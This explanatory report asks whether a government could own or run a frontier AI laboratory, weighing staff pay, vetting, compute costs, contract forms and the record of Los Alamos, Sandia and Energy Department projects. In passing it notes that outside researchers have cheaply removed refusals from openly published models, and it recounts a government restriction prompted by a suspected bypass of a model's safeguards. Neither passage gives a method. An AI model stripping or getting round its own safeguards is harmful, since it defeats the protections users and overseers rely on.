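# Could a government run a frontier AI laboratory? Staff, clearances, computing and the record of state-run science

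## What a frontier AI laboratory does and what a government would have to take on

A frontier AI laboratory is an organisation that trains artificial intelligence models that are among the most capable of their day. Most are American: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; xAI, now part of the rocket company SpaceX; and the AI division of Meta. Some politicians and writers want a government to own such a laboratory or direct its work. A laboratory that the state owns or directs is nationalized, whether civil servants or a contractor's employees do the work.

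### How a laboratory makes a model

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, together with a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. In pretraining, the first stage of training, computers predict each next piece of an enormous body of text and other data, and adjust the parameters a little after every batch to improve later predictions. This computation, called a training run, can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

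Post-training turns the model into something people can use. Staff train it on examples of good answers, then set it tasks, score its attempts, and shift the parameters towards whatever scored well. They also train it to refuse certain requests, following the laboratory's rules. These refusals are built into the parameters, so a government that obtained a copy of the model would get them too. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier laboratory, imagines a defence department with such a copy having to go back to an unwilling company for a new version. Removing refusals is probably easier than that suggests, since outside researchers have done it quite cheaply with openly published models, but making the next, better model is much harder.

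The hard part is mostly experimentation. A large run is too expensive to experiment with, so researchers test an idea, such as a different mix of data or a change to the network's design, on small models, then train a series of larger ones to check whether the gain holds up. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) describes the run behind a named model as the last step of a long process that includes experiments, the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by models), and the training of whole models that the company never releases. Epoch AI, the research group that published the article, estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final runs. A government that budgeted only for one giant run would therefore be paying for the smaller part of the work.

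A frontier laboratory also has no fixed recipe to hand over to a government. According to jhallard, experiments sometimes succeed for reasons nobody understands, and a run that looked ordinary can give disappointing results that take painstaking work to diagnose. Much depends on judgement under time pressure, and some on luck.

Once a model is finished, the laboratory serves it to users, which means running it on data-centre chips every time someone sends a request. Serving brings in the revenue but accounts for a minority of the computing. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Most of the computing went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, as Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most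 of its compute goes to R&D*, reports from the company's share prospectus. If a state had taken over the company and closed the public service to concentrate on research, on these figures it would have saved under $3 billion in those six months and given up $16.3 billion of revenue. It would also have lost the record of what users ask for and where the model fails them, which laboratories use in post-training.

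### How large the laboratories are

A frontier AI laboratory has a small staff by the standards of big government projects. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026 (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*).

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how much computing power laboratories had at the end of 2025, counted in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. OpenAI had data centres drawing 1.9 gigawatts, or about 1.7 million H100s. Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts and probably a million H100s or more, though the gigawatt figure comes from an internal memo at OpenAI, its rival. xAI had 600,000 to 700,000 H100s. Epoch calls all of these estimates tentative. The growth rate matters more for a government than the level. OpenAI's computing power rose about fourfold a year in both 2024 and 2025. At that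 rate, a laboratory that started level with OpenAI and added no computing power for a year would end the year with about a quarter of OpenAI's.

OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion, according to a Financial Times report cited in Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026). In testimony, its president, Greg Brockman, put its 2026 spending on computing alone at $50 billion. The company expects revenue of $35 billion for the year, according to Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026). It was on track to use up $45 billion in cash, according to people familiar with its finances cited in The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). By contrast, Nolan puts Anthropic's operating loss for the first half of 2026 at $693 million, and its operations brought in $3.9 billion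 more cash than they used. The burden on a treasury would therefore depend heavily on which company the state took over and whether its customers stayed.

Either way, the state would inherit the laboratory's commitments to suppliers. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts Anthropic's computing contracts at $630 billion, of which the company cannot cancel 70%, or about $441 billion, even if it never uses the machines. Other totals from the same prospectus are up to $567 billion (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*) and roughly $800 billion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). OpenAI told investors in February that its computing would cost around $600 billion, and by July it had raised this to $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*).

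OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing from cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Anthropic's capital spending in the first half of 2026 was only $482 million. A government that took over Anthropic would therefore acquire its staff, code, model parameters and bills, but hardly any data centres. To secure the machines, it would have to honour the rental contracts, renegotiate them, or take over the cloud companies too.

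### Legal power and state capacity

Nationalizing AI companies has moved from speculation into ordinary politics within about two years. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as good as people across all intellectual work. In February 2026 the US Department of War (the Pentagon) quarrelled with Anthropic because it would not let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for steering industry towards defence needs, and then designated the company a supply chain risk. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reports that in June President Trump said the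 government might take equity stakes in leading AI companies. In July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting a 5% stake, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* notes that a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization" among possible responses to superintelligence. By October the journalist Spencer Ackerman was demanding nationalization outright in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). There is also organised opposition, such as the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

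A government that only owned shares in a laboratory, say 5%, would not have to hire staff or train models. Even a much larger stake in Anthropic would not bring control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and a separate trust has the right to elect most of the board. The government would face the difficulties of running a laboratory once its officials, or a contractor answering to them, decided what the laboratory trains and whom it employs.

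From that point, a government is limited less by its legal power than by its state capacity, meaning its ability to carry out what it has decided to do. The sociologist Michael Mann made a similar distinction in 1984 between "despotic" power, the range of things rulers may do without negotiating with society, and "infrastructural" power, their ability to get decisions carried out across the country. A state can have plenty of one and little of the other. China's government, for example, can pressure companies in ways that Washington cannot. But The Cairo Review argues that "compulsion is not the same as frontier performance": a Chinese laboratory that lost its best researchers, or spent its time reporting to officials, could fall behind however much computing the state gave it.

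The gap showed on a small scale in 2026, when the United States government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, an Anthropic model, because it believed someone had found a way around the model's safeguards. The Cairo Review describes officials, intelligence agencies, cloud providers and laboratories improvising a decision, and treats the episode as a question of who had the authority. It looks at least as much like a question of capacity, because the government could impose the restriction but nobody had a settled procedure for checking whether the technical concern behind it was sound.

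### Two starting views

People who think a government could do this usually begin with the atomic bomb and the Moon landings, as the commission did in its choice of words. The Manhattan Project employed around 130,000 people at its peak and produced a working weapon about three years after the army took charge. Apollo drew on some 400,000 people and put astronauts on the Moon eight years after President Kennedy set the goal. In both cases the science or engineering was uncertain at the outset, but the state could spend heavily without expecting a financial return and have suppliers fill its orders first. A company of 5,300 people seems manageable by comparison.

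The Manhattan Project and the Apollo program are only loose precedents for a government-run frontier laboratory. The first aimed to build a working bomb and the second to land people on the Moon, so it was clear when each had succeeded. A frontier laboratory has to keep level with whichever competitor is currently best, so its work has no end point. Neither project had to compete with private firms selling the same thing or hire its key people away from them. Money is also less of an advantage than it was. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or more than $30 billion at today's prices, and OpenAI planned to spend more than the inflation-adjusted figure on computing in 2026 alone. In both projects, organizations outside the government did most of the work. The University of California ran the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, and aerospace companies built the Apollo spacecraft. The two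 projects show that a state can pay for and direct a huge technical effort, but not that it can run a laboratory day to day.

On the opposing view, a laboratory's main asset is its speed, and government control would slow it down. jhallard makes this case from the inside. A good model attracts users, whose behaviour supplies training data and whose payments buy more chips. It also speeds up work on its successor, because most of a laboratory's daily work is programming and the model can write code. xAI's staff reportedly used Claude for programming until Anthropic cut them off. These advantages compound, so a small delay grows into a large one. In jhallard's scenario, the government forces its way in step by step, but what it gains at each step is already going out of date. A model it obtains by compulsion falls behind the frontier within a quarter. By the end, the government controls a company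 that moves "at the speed of Lockheed Martin", the defence contractor. The company slows partly because departing staff take with them their tacit knowledge, the know-how they never wrote down.

The conclusion of this thought experiment depends a good deal on the assumptions that the laboratory resists, the government bullies it, and rival private laboratories carry on as before, ready to take its staff and customers. A state that founded a new laboratory, bought a willing one or took over the whole industry at once would not set off the same chain of events, though in the last case foreign rivals would remain. One of jhallard's own examples also weakens the contrast between public and private. Meta offered researchers tens of millions of dollars each but, when jhallard wrote in 2026, had still not regained a place among the leaders. If a rich private company with its own data centres can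 fail at this, some of the difficulty comes from the work itself and not from government.

The argument about speed is still the more useful of the two because it implies delays in specific areas, such as hiring, vetting and purchasing. Governments have long records in all of them, which can be examined.

### What running it well would mean

The standard has to be relative. A state laboratory that improved every year would still fail if private or foreign laboratories improved faster, since the usual reason for having one is to hold the best models or to control them. There is not much slack, either. jhallard put the American lead over Chinese laboratories at about seven months in early 2026, so a single delay of that length, if it held up the whole laboratory, would use up the lead. Five abilities are worth testing against what governments have done before:

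- The state has to hire researchers whom private laboratories also want, under public rules on pay. By jhallard's estimate a researcher at the 99th percentile may earn fifty times what one at the 75th does, a spread that no ordinary civil service scale allows for.
- It has to clear them, which means deciding who may see secret work, in a field that recruits from all over the world and changes faster than most vetting does.
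- It has to keep them once they answer to officials. Many of the most important researchers are already rich enough to leave whenever they like.
- It has to equip them with enough computing, and then with several times more the following year, for as long as rivals keep growing at the recent rate.
- It has to direct the work, which covers choosing what to train, running software projects whose requirements shift every few weeks, and noticing early, from evidence its own staff did not pick to please it, that the laboratory has begun to slip.

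## Choosing the legal form: agency, contractor-operated laboratory or government corporation

A state laboratory's pay scale and purchasing rules depend mainly on its legal form, so a government would have to choose the form before hiring anyone. The United States has used at least five legal forms.

### Five possible forms

The simplest legal form is an ordinary agency whose researchers are civil servants. The head of the department can replace the director and redirect the work without renegotiating anything. But the laboratory must hire and pay under civil service rules and buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's general purchasing rules. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, already operates under these limits. According to *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*,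 a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, new PhDs who join AI companies often receive twice the pay cap that applies to nearly all government workers, and senior researchers five times the cap or more.

A new agency can start quickly if it takes over an existing organization. NASA opened in October 1958, about two months after President Eisenhower signed the law creating it, but it inherited some 8,000 staff from an older aeronautics agency. CAISI is far too small to provide a similar base for an AI agency.

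In a contractor-operated laboratory, the government owns the site and equipment, and a university, company or nonprofit manages the laboratory and employs the staff. Contractors run 16 of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, including Los Alamos. The contractor sets salaries, but federal law limits how much of each salary the government will reimburse.

Those 16 laboratories are also federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), a wider class of research bodies funded mostly by the government and run by outside organisations under long-term agreements. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs Lincoln Laboratory, an FFRDC that works on radar and other defence electronics for the Pentagon. Another FFRDC, the nonprofit Aerospace Corporation, advises the military on rockets and satellites and was created because of a conflict of interest. In the 1950s the Air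 Force relied on a subsidiary of the company later known as TRW to oversee its missile contractors, and other firms disliked showing their designs to a competitor's subsidiary. After criticism in Congress, the Air Force moved much of this work to the new nonprofit in 1960. If a government asked OpenAI to run a laboratory that pooled the methods of several AI companies, the others would presumably object for the same reason.

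A government corporation is a state-owned company with its own board and usually its own revenue. The best-known American example is the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which sells electricity in seven states. Its employees work for the federal government, but Congress lets it base their pay on what other employers pay, including private utilities, and its chief executives have earned millions of dollars a year. It buys under its own rules and covers its costs from electricity sales and borrowing. On paper this looks like the best fit for an AI laboratory with paying customers, but no agency may create or acquire such a corporation unless Congress passes a law specifically allowing it. The freedom over pay also has political limits, and a frontier laboratory would be open to the same complaints as the TVA. In 2020 President Trump removed two TVA board members, including the chairman, over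 a plan to outsource technology jobs to firms that employed foreign workers. He also complained that the chief executive, who earned about $8 million, was overpaid.

Finally, the government could leave an existing company intact and hire it as the operating contractor. The government would buy the model parameters, the code and perhaps some chips, and the company would keep using them under contract. Staff would keep their employer and managers, and their salaries if the contract allowed it.

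| Form | Who employs the staff | Pay and purchasing | Who bears overruns | Who can dismiss the director | Time to set up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | The government | Civil service pay; FAR | Treasury, if Congress votes the money | Department head or President | Weeks inside an existing agency; otherwise Congress must act first |
| Contractor-operated laboratory | The contractor | Contractor's pay, up to what the government will repay; contractor's purchasing system, which the department approves | Treasury | Contractor's board; the department can apply pressure through the contract | Under six months for Sandia in 1949; about a year for its last competition |
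| Other FFRDC | A university, nonprofit or firm | Similar, under the sponsor's agreement | Mostly the sponsoring agency | The operator's board | 12 to 18 months |
| Government corporation | The corporation | Whatever its founding law allows | Customers and lenders, then probably the Treasury | Its board, whose members the President appoints | An act of Congress, then months |
| Existing company as contractor | The company | Company pay and purchasing, as far as the contract allows | Treasury, if the contract repays costs | The company's board | Months if the company is willing |

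The closer the legal form is to an agency, the more directly officials generally control the laboratory and the stricter its pay and hiring rules. The government corporation is a partial exception, because the President can change its board while its pay stays outside the normal scales. Direct control is less useful when officials cannot judge the research, because they will not know when to dismiss the director. An agency that cannot pay for expertise is less likely to have officials who can make that judgment.

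### How a management and operating contract works

The Energy Department runs its laboratories through management and operating contracts. *Subpart 17.6* (2026) of the FAR defines these as agreements for a contractor to operate, on the government's behalf, a government-owned or government-controlled establishment that mainly serves one or more major government programmes. An agency needs authority from Congress to sign one. The Energy Department has that authority, but the Commerce Department, for example, might have to request it.

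The head of the agency must first authorise each contract personally. Only officials, not the contractor, may supervise government staff, exercise regulatory powers or decide basic policy. A company running a state AI laboratory could train a model, but officials would have to decide policy questions such as which foreign governments could use it.

The department then holds a competition or extends the existing contract. At least every five years it must review whether a change would meaningfully improve performance or cost. According to the rules, the government often has little ability to create competition for such specialised work. Long tenures are common. In July 2026 the University of Chicago's company, which has held the current contract for Argonne National Laboratory since 2006, received another five years (Bennet, 2026, *Energy Department Signs Contract to Extend Management of Argonne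 National Laboratory*). A contract may also contain options, which let the government extend it on terms already agreed. The department's nuclear weapons agency used its last option at the Savannah River nuclear site to keep the contractor until September 2027 (Bennet, 2026, *NNSA Extends Savannah River Site Contract with SRNS Through 2027*). The department does sometimes hold competitions, and it opened one in September 2026 for the Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education (Jamison, 2026, *DOE Opens Competition for ORISE Management Contract*).

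The department repays the contractor's allowable costs, so if a project runs over budget, either the Treasury pays or the laboratory cuts other spending. This arrangement suits research whose cost nobody can predict, but it gives the contractor little financial reason to economise.

The government usually pays the contractor a fee on top of its costs, and part of that fee may depend on an annual score. Lockheed Martin, the contractor in the 1990s at Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of nuclear weapons, donated major portions of its fee to local communities, according to Sandia's *Lockheed Martin and DOE agree to new Sandia National Labs operations contract*. In 2014 the government raised the guaranteed part of the fee to $25 million a year and put less money at risk, according to *In Sandia Extension, NNSA Ups Available Fixed Fee* (Jacobson, 2014). HigherGov's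 database entry for Sandia's present contract, *DENA0003525*, lists it as cost plus fixed fee. Losing a fee of this size would hardly punish a company with revenue of $16.3 billion in half a year, as Anthropic had in early 2026.

Hiring a contractor frees a laboratory from civil service rules, but the department keeps control mainly through its right to intervene. The contract must give the government broad and continuing rights to involve itself in technical and managerial decisions. Federal employees in a site office at or near the laboratory exercise many of these rights by approving plans, checking safety and security, and enforcing the department's operating directives. These directives accumulate, and *DOE Updates National Lab Operating Directives* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the department cut outdated and duplicative ones in August 2026, drawing on more than 30 years of recommendations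 from Congress, auditors and outside reviewers. A frontier laboratory under the same department could not count on faster reform.

### The rules for federally funded centres

Status as a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) brings further conditions. The Energy Department's contract for operating a laboratory also serves as the agreement that establishes the laboratory as an FFRDC, under a clause reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Federally funded research and development center sponsoring agreement*.

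The government is rewriting these conditions as part of a general overhaul of the FAR. Agencies adopted the new text through temporary deviations from the old rules, and the Pentagon told its contracting officers to use the new research chapter from February 2026. In June the White House budget office announced the first of three batches of proposed rules to make the overhaul permanent (OMB 2026).

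The FAR Council's new text, *FAR Overhaul*, allows a university, nonprofit or industrial firm to run a federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC) under a renewable agreement of up to five years. To found one, an agency must verify that existing sources cannot meet the need equally well, publish a notice at least 90 days ahead, and get its head's approval. It must also have enough government expertise available to evaluate the work. If the centre will use defence money, the agency must also report to Congress and wait 60 days.

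FAS found that the National Cybersecurity FFRDC, the only one the Commerce Department sponsors, took 17 months from its first notice in April 2013 to the award of its contract. The old rules required three notices, also over 90 days. The notices accounted for only a small part of the 17 months, so cutting two of them will probably not shorten the process much. Seventeen months is more than twice the lead that jhallard estimated American laboratories had over Chinese ones in early 2026.

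A bigger difficulty for a frontier laboratory is that an FFRDC may not use its privileged access to government information or facilities to compete with the private sector. Selling a chatbot that runs on government machines would almost certainly break that rule. A company could put its state work into a separate unit and keep selling its own models through the rest of the business, but it would then have to divide its best researchers between the two. The Energy Department's weapons factories have management and operating contracts without being FFRDCs, so a state laboratory might avoid the restriction the same way, though it would still need legal authority to sell to the public.

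### AT&T at Sandia

Sandia is the best precedent for borrowing a company's management. In early 1949 it was a branch of Los Alamos in Albuquerque that assembled atomic bombs and made parts for them. The University of California, which ran Los Alamos, thought weapons engineering was unsuitable for a university in peacetime and asked to stop managing Sandia. The Atomic Energy Commission, a predecessor of the Energy Department, wanted industrial management. It chose AT&T, the telephone monopoly, which owned Bell Telephone Laboratories for research and Western Electric for manufacturing.

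President Truman wrote to AT&T's president, Leroy Wilson, on 13 May, and a Western Electric subsidiary took over Sandia on 1 November, according to Sandia Lab News' *Timeline shows key negotiations that launched Sandia Lab* (2019). That was fast, but Wilson had conditions. The Justice Department had sued in January to separate Western Electric from the rest of AT&T. Furman's *Contracting in the National Interest* (1988), Sandia's own history of the contract, recounts Wilson's complaint that the government was trying to break up the combination it now wanted to hire. Wilson obtained assurances that the contract would not count against AT&T in court. The contract did not save AT&T from strict regulation, which it accepted in a 1956 settlement, but the company kept Western Electric.

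Wilson also refused any fee, partly because the public might accuse AT&T of profiting from weapons. General James McCormack, who negotiated for the commission, wanted AT&T to take one so that the commission could make it "pay for blunders". Western Electric's Fred Lack refused, arguing that a company working for nothing should be free to follow "good industrial practice" instead of a detailed list of permitted costs. The commission gave way, which left it with no fee to withhold if AT&T made mistakes.

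The resulting company, Sandia Corporation, put its $1,000 of capital into savings bonds. Four Western Electric executives made up its board and elected its president. The government owned the buildings and furniture, and Sandia paid its bills from a government bank account. According to Furman, the government repaid all of Sandia's costs except those caused by wilful misconduct or bad faith by the controlling officers. The government also accepted liability for injuries and damage to outsiders, even where the contractor had been negligent, because no company would otherwise have taken on work with atomic weapons. An AI company might well ask for the same protection.

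In return, the commission kept control of security, records and patents. AT&T could sell Sandia only communications equipment until a new contract lifted the restriction in 1983.

AT&T sent very few people to Sandia. Of the 1,742 employees on the first day, 14 came from the Bell companies, and nearly all the others had been working there for the University of California. The Bell contingent grew to about 70 by 1953, but by 1987 it was 13 of 8,200 employees. Bell people held many of the top posts, and Sandia could borrow specialists from anywhere in the Bell System.

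According to Sandia National Laboratories' *1990s*, the arrangement lasted until 1 October 1993, when Martin Marietta, soon to become part of Lockheed Martin, took over. The change gave employees reason to worry about their benefits, which had been part of the bidding. Sandia Lab News (1993) reported in July that some details were still under negotiation.

Furman concludes that Sandia thrived under AT&T. Sandia itself published that conclusion, but both sides were probably reasonably content, since they kept renewing the contract for 44 years. The case may be a weaker precedent for AI. AT&T made its money from telephone service and Sandia's products had no civilian market, so AT&T gave up no business by running the laboratory for nothing. An AI company would be handing over its main product. AT&T also supplied managers for a workforce that the government was already paying, whereas a government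 that took over Anthropic would need most of its 5,300 employees to stay. The Sandia contract is a better guide for a government that has already built an AI laboratory and wants a company such as Google to manage it.

### Proposals for a national AI laboratory

The most detailed recent proposal is much more modest than a nationalized frontier laboratory. FAS wants the Commerce Department to sponsor a National AI Laboratory, as an FFRDC, within two years. It would develop ways to measure what AI models can do, look for security risks, and advise on standards and export controls. A small version would have dozens of staff and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. FAS compares the full version to the Software Engineering Institute, a Pentagon FFRDC with about 700 staff and a budget of some $130 million. Anthropic spent that much on computing and infrastructure in less than three days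 in the first half of 2026. The laboratory would mostly study models that others had already trained, so its success would be weak evidence that a government could train the best ones.

Its recruitment plan is still relevant. FAS expects researchers to accept less than industry pay in return for important problems, a public mission and the freedom to publish, and it points to senior people in industry who have sought university jobs at far lower salaries. That may work for a laboratory that studies other people's models, but one guarding the country's most valuable model could hardly let its staff publish how they built it. The plan is also somewhat circular, because CAISI would supply the government expertise needed to judge the new laboratory but has to recruit under the same civil service rules that the laboratory is meant to escape.

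Two other proposals do cover frontier training. One, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), assumes that the US government has brought all such work into one project. It recommends that Congress give a board of technical experts binding authority over key decisions, especially the training of new models. The director would then answer both to an employer who could dismiss them and to a board that could forbid a training run. This could make the project safer, but each approval would take time, and the board would need the same scarce experts as the laboratory.

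In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) prefers a partnership between companies, the United States and its allies. It would start with a pilot project, expand if the pilot went well, and only later absorb the remaining private efforts. Starting small would let governments find out whether they could run such a laboratory before they depended on it. But Belfield expects that building such institutions may take years or decades, and in the meantime the companies would keep training models without them.

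## How contractor-operated laboratories have performed

Contractors have run American nuclear laboratories and weapons plants since 1943. They built the first atomic bomb, and more recently they have been designing a plutonium plant whose estimated cost more than doubled before they finished the design. Their results have varied much more than the type of contract, so contract type alone cannot explain the results.

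### Wartime Los Alamos

General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge of the Manhattan Project, at first wanted the scientists at Los Alamos to become army officers. Two leading physicists, Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi, thought military discipline would ruin the research. Bacher agreed to come, but wrote that his acceptance would count as his resignation on the day the army took over the laboratory. Groves agreed to a compromise in which the University of California would employ the scientists as civilians until the work reached large-scale trials. The army was then supposed to take charge, but it never did.

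Under a contract that ran from January 1943, the university paid the staff and bought supplies, though its officials did not at first know what the laboratory was for. Groves controlled the site, its security and its access to scarce materials, and left the organisation of research to the director, J. Robert Oppenheimer. To protect secrecy, Groves wanted each group to know only what its own task required, but Oppenheimer held a regular colloquium where scientists heard about one another's problems. This openness exposed more of the work to Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team who was passing the bomb's design to the Soviet Union.

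The arrangement faced its hardest test in the summer of 1944. The laboratory had planned a plutonium bomb that would fire one piece of plutonium into another down a gun barrel. Measurements on plutonium from the first reactors showed that it gave off too many stray neutrons, so the bomb would have blown itself apart before the pieces met. Oppenheimer needed the agreement of Groves and a few senior advisers to change course. He dropped the plutonium gun in July, and by mid-August he had reorganised much of the laboratory around implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium. The implosion bomb worked in the New Mexico desert eleven months later.

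Los Alamos cost about $74 million up to the end of 1945, less than 4% of the Manhattan Project's total. Most of the money went to the factories that made uranium and plutonium, so Groves could let the scientists waste some effort without much affecting the budget. In a frontier AI laboratory, experiments are the main expense, so a government would probably watch them more closely.

### The Exascale Computing Project

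The best recent case is a software project that the Energy Department began in 2016 to write programs for exascale computers, which perform at least a billion billion operations a second. The department was buying the computers separately. The project had a staff of about 1,000 people in national laboratories, universities and companies, according to *Scalable Delivery of Scalable Libraries and Tools* (Heroux, 2023). Nearly 3,000 people received funding at some point, according to Berkeley Lab, one of the laboratories involved.

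The project finished slightly under its total budget of $1,812.3 million, its last director told the department's advisers (Diachin 2024, *DOE Exascale Computing Project*). It needed two three-month extensions because the computers were late. Its managers had agreed measurable targets in advance, and outside experts checked the results. Eleven scientific programs had to run at least 50 times better than at the start, and ten did. Of 14 others, 12 ran their assigned problem on an exascale machine. The pass mark was low, at about half the programs in each group, and the project easily exceeded it. One program, which simulates particle accelerators, ran 500 times better than in 2016. Computer manufacturers met all 267 of their research milestones.

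In *Exascale Computing Project*, former director Kothe (2025) credits a "light Fed touch". The project dealt with only three federal sponsors over its lifetime, and they let its leaders move money and change plans. Diachin counts 366 formal changes after the department approved the budget and schedule. Even so, Kothe guesses that the department's rules for construction projects, which also governed this one, wasted about 10% of the cost and time. The leadership team was largely unavailable for two to three months before each review. In the early years, many research teams found the project's money painful because it required so much reporting.

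The project's handling of AI is the most worrying part of its record for a government that wants to run a frontier AI laboratory. The project began a year before Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and ended more than a year after ChatGPT appeared. Kothe estimates that less than 5% of its spending went to AI. It took six months to persuade the sponsors to start any formal work on AI, and the project then set aside $500,000 for each of eight laboratories. People treated the statement of purpose that the department had approved in 2016 as "Commandments" set in stone. In the same years OpenAI gave up robotics and game-playing to concentrate on language models. Kothe thinks the project could have moved towards AI more aggressively, but without abandoning what it had promised to deliver. That position is reasonable for the head of a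 project with fixed targets, but a laboratory that held to it would not stay at the frontier.

The project also ended without a successor. Diachin reports that about half of the teams writing scientific programs kept at least half of their funding, and that the project lost key people before it finished because there was no plan for what came next.

### Lasers, uranium and plutonium

Contractors have done much worse at large construction projects. The National Ignition Facility, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, fires 192 laser beams at a target containing a capsule of hydrogen fuel to make the hydrogen fuse. Construction began in 1997. In 1999 the Energy Secretary praised the project for being on budget and on schedule, but within months the laboratory admitted that it was over budget and late. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes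 for Congress, blamed poor management at Livermore and poor oversight by the department. Livermore finished the machine in 2009 and missed a 2012 deadline for ignition, the point at which fusion releases more energy than the lasers deliver. It achieved ignition in December 2022, when the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules and fusion released 3.15. Despite the delay, Livermore was the first laboratory in the world to do this, and no other was close.

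The Uranium Processing Facility in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, is meant to replace old buildings that process uranium for weapons and submarine fuel, including one from 1945. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, began planning it in 2004. In 2012 the designers found that the equipment would not fit, and raising the roof by 13 feet added about half a billion dollars to the cost. In documents cited in GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026), the NNSA blames the contractor for more recent overruns. The contractor forecast costs badly, left penalties for late delivery out of important subcontracts, and revised its plans so often that nobody could tell how far behind the project was.

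Plutonium pits are the cores of nuclear weapons, and the United States has not made them regularly since 1989. The law requires the capacity to make at least 80 a year by 2030, but officials admitted in 2022 that they would not meet this requirement. The plan is for Los Alamos to make 30 a year and for a new plant at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina to make 50. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2023) found at least $18 billion to $24 billion of potential costs in NNSA's budget documents but no complete estimate, and NNSA still had none by April 2026. In October 2026 NNSA set a budget of $23.5 billion for just the main building at Savannah River, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026).

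| Project | Earlier cost estimate | Latest cost | Earlier completion date | Latest completion date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, with supporting research | $2.1 billion | $3.3 billion in GAO's 2000 report; about $3.5 billion in the end | About 2002 | 2009 |
| Uranium Processing Facility | $6.5 billion (2018) | $10.35 billion | Full operation by 2026 | Full operation in 2034 |
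| Savannah River pit plant, main building | $6.9 billion to $11.1 billion | $23.5 billion | 2035 at the latest | September 2035, possibly later |

The figures for the uranium plant come from a GAO report of September 2025. Across all NNSA projects with approved budgets, overruns rose from $2.1 billion in 2023 to $4.8 billion in June 2025, and combined delays rose from 9 years to 30. Two buildings at the uranium plant account for almost 80% of the extra cost, but nine of the 16 projects had overrun by more than 20% or were expected to. NNSA's goal is to finish 90% of its projects within 10% of budget.

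Nuclear construction is an extreme case. Few firms can make the sealed cabinets in which people handle plutonium, and a data centre has no risk comparable to a criticality accident, in which too much plutonium in one place starts a chain reaction. These overruns are therefore weak evidence about whether a contractor could train a model, but better evidence about whether officials would notice if the training were going badly. The Department of Energy (2026) said that the Savannah River contractor "underperformed" on the pit plant in fiscal 2025. Work due that year was late, as was the cost estimate that NNSA needed for its budget. ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) notes that the contractor's overall rating was still "Very Good".

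### The contract changes of 2006 and 2018

The University of California ran Los Alamos alone for 63 years. It lost that position after a series of security and management scandals, some of which proved less serious than they had seemed.

In 1999 Los Alamos dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a weapons scientist whom investigators suspected of spying for China. Prosecutors brought 59 charges and kept him in jail for nine months, mostly in solitary confinement. They never charged him with espionage, and he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling secret data. Congress responded by creating the National Nuclear Security Administration, which opened in 2000. A few months later two hard drives of weapons data vanished from a vault at the laboratory and turned up behind a photocopier. In 2002 the laboratory fired two investigators who were looking into theft and purchasing fraud among its staff. The director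 resigned, and in 2003 the Energy Secretary announced that the University of California would have to compete for its contract to run the laboratory.

The most expensive incident came in July 2004, when an inventory showed that two secret computer disks were missing. The new director, Peter Nanos, stopped nearly all work at the laboratory, and parts of it did not fully reopen for more than six months. Investigators concluded that the disks had never existed, although someone had made bar codes for them. Estimates of the shutdown's cost range from about $120 million to $370 million. NNSA cut the university's fee for the year by about two-thirds, to $2.9 million. Employees attacked Nanos on a blog called *LANL: The Real Story*, and he left in May 2005.

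In June 2006 a for-profit company, Los Alamos National Security, took over the laboratory. The university remained a partner, alongside the engineering company Bechtel and two other firms. NNSA hoped that industrial partners would bring discipline and that a larger fee would give it some influence over them. The maximum fee rose from under $9 million a year to more than $70 million. The new company also had to set up its own pension scheme and pay a state tax that the university had been exempt from. The laboratory's budget did not grow enough to cover these costs, so it had less money for its work.

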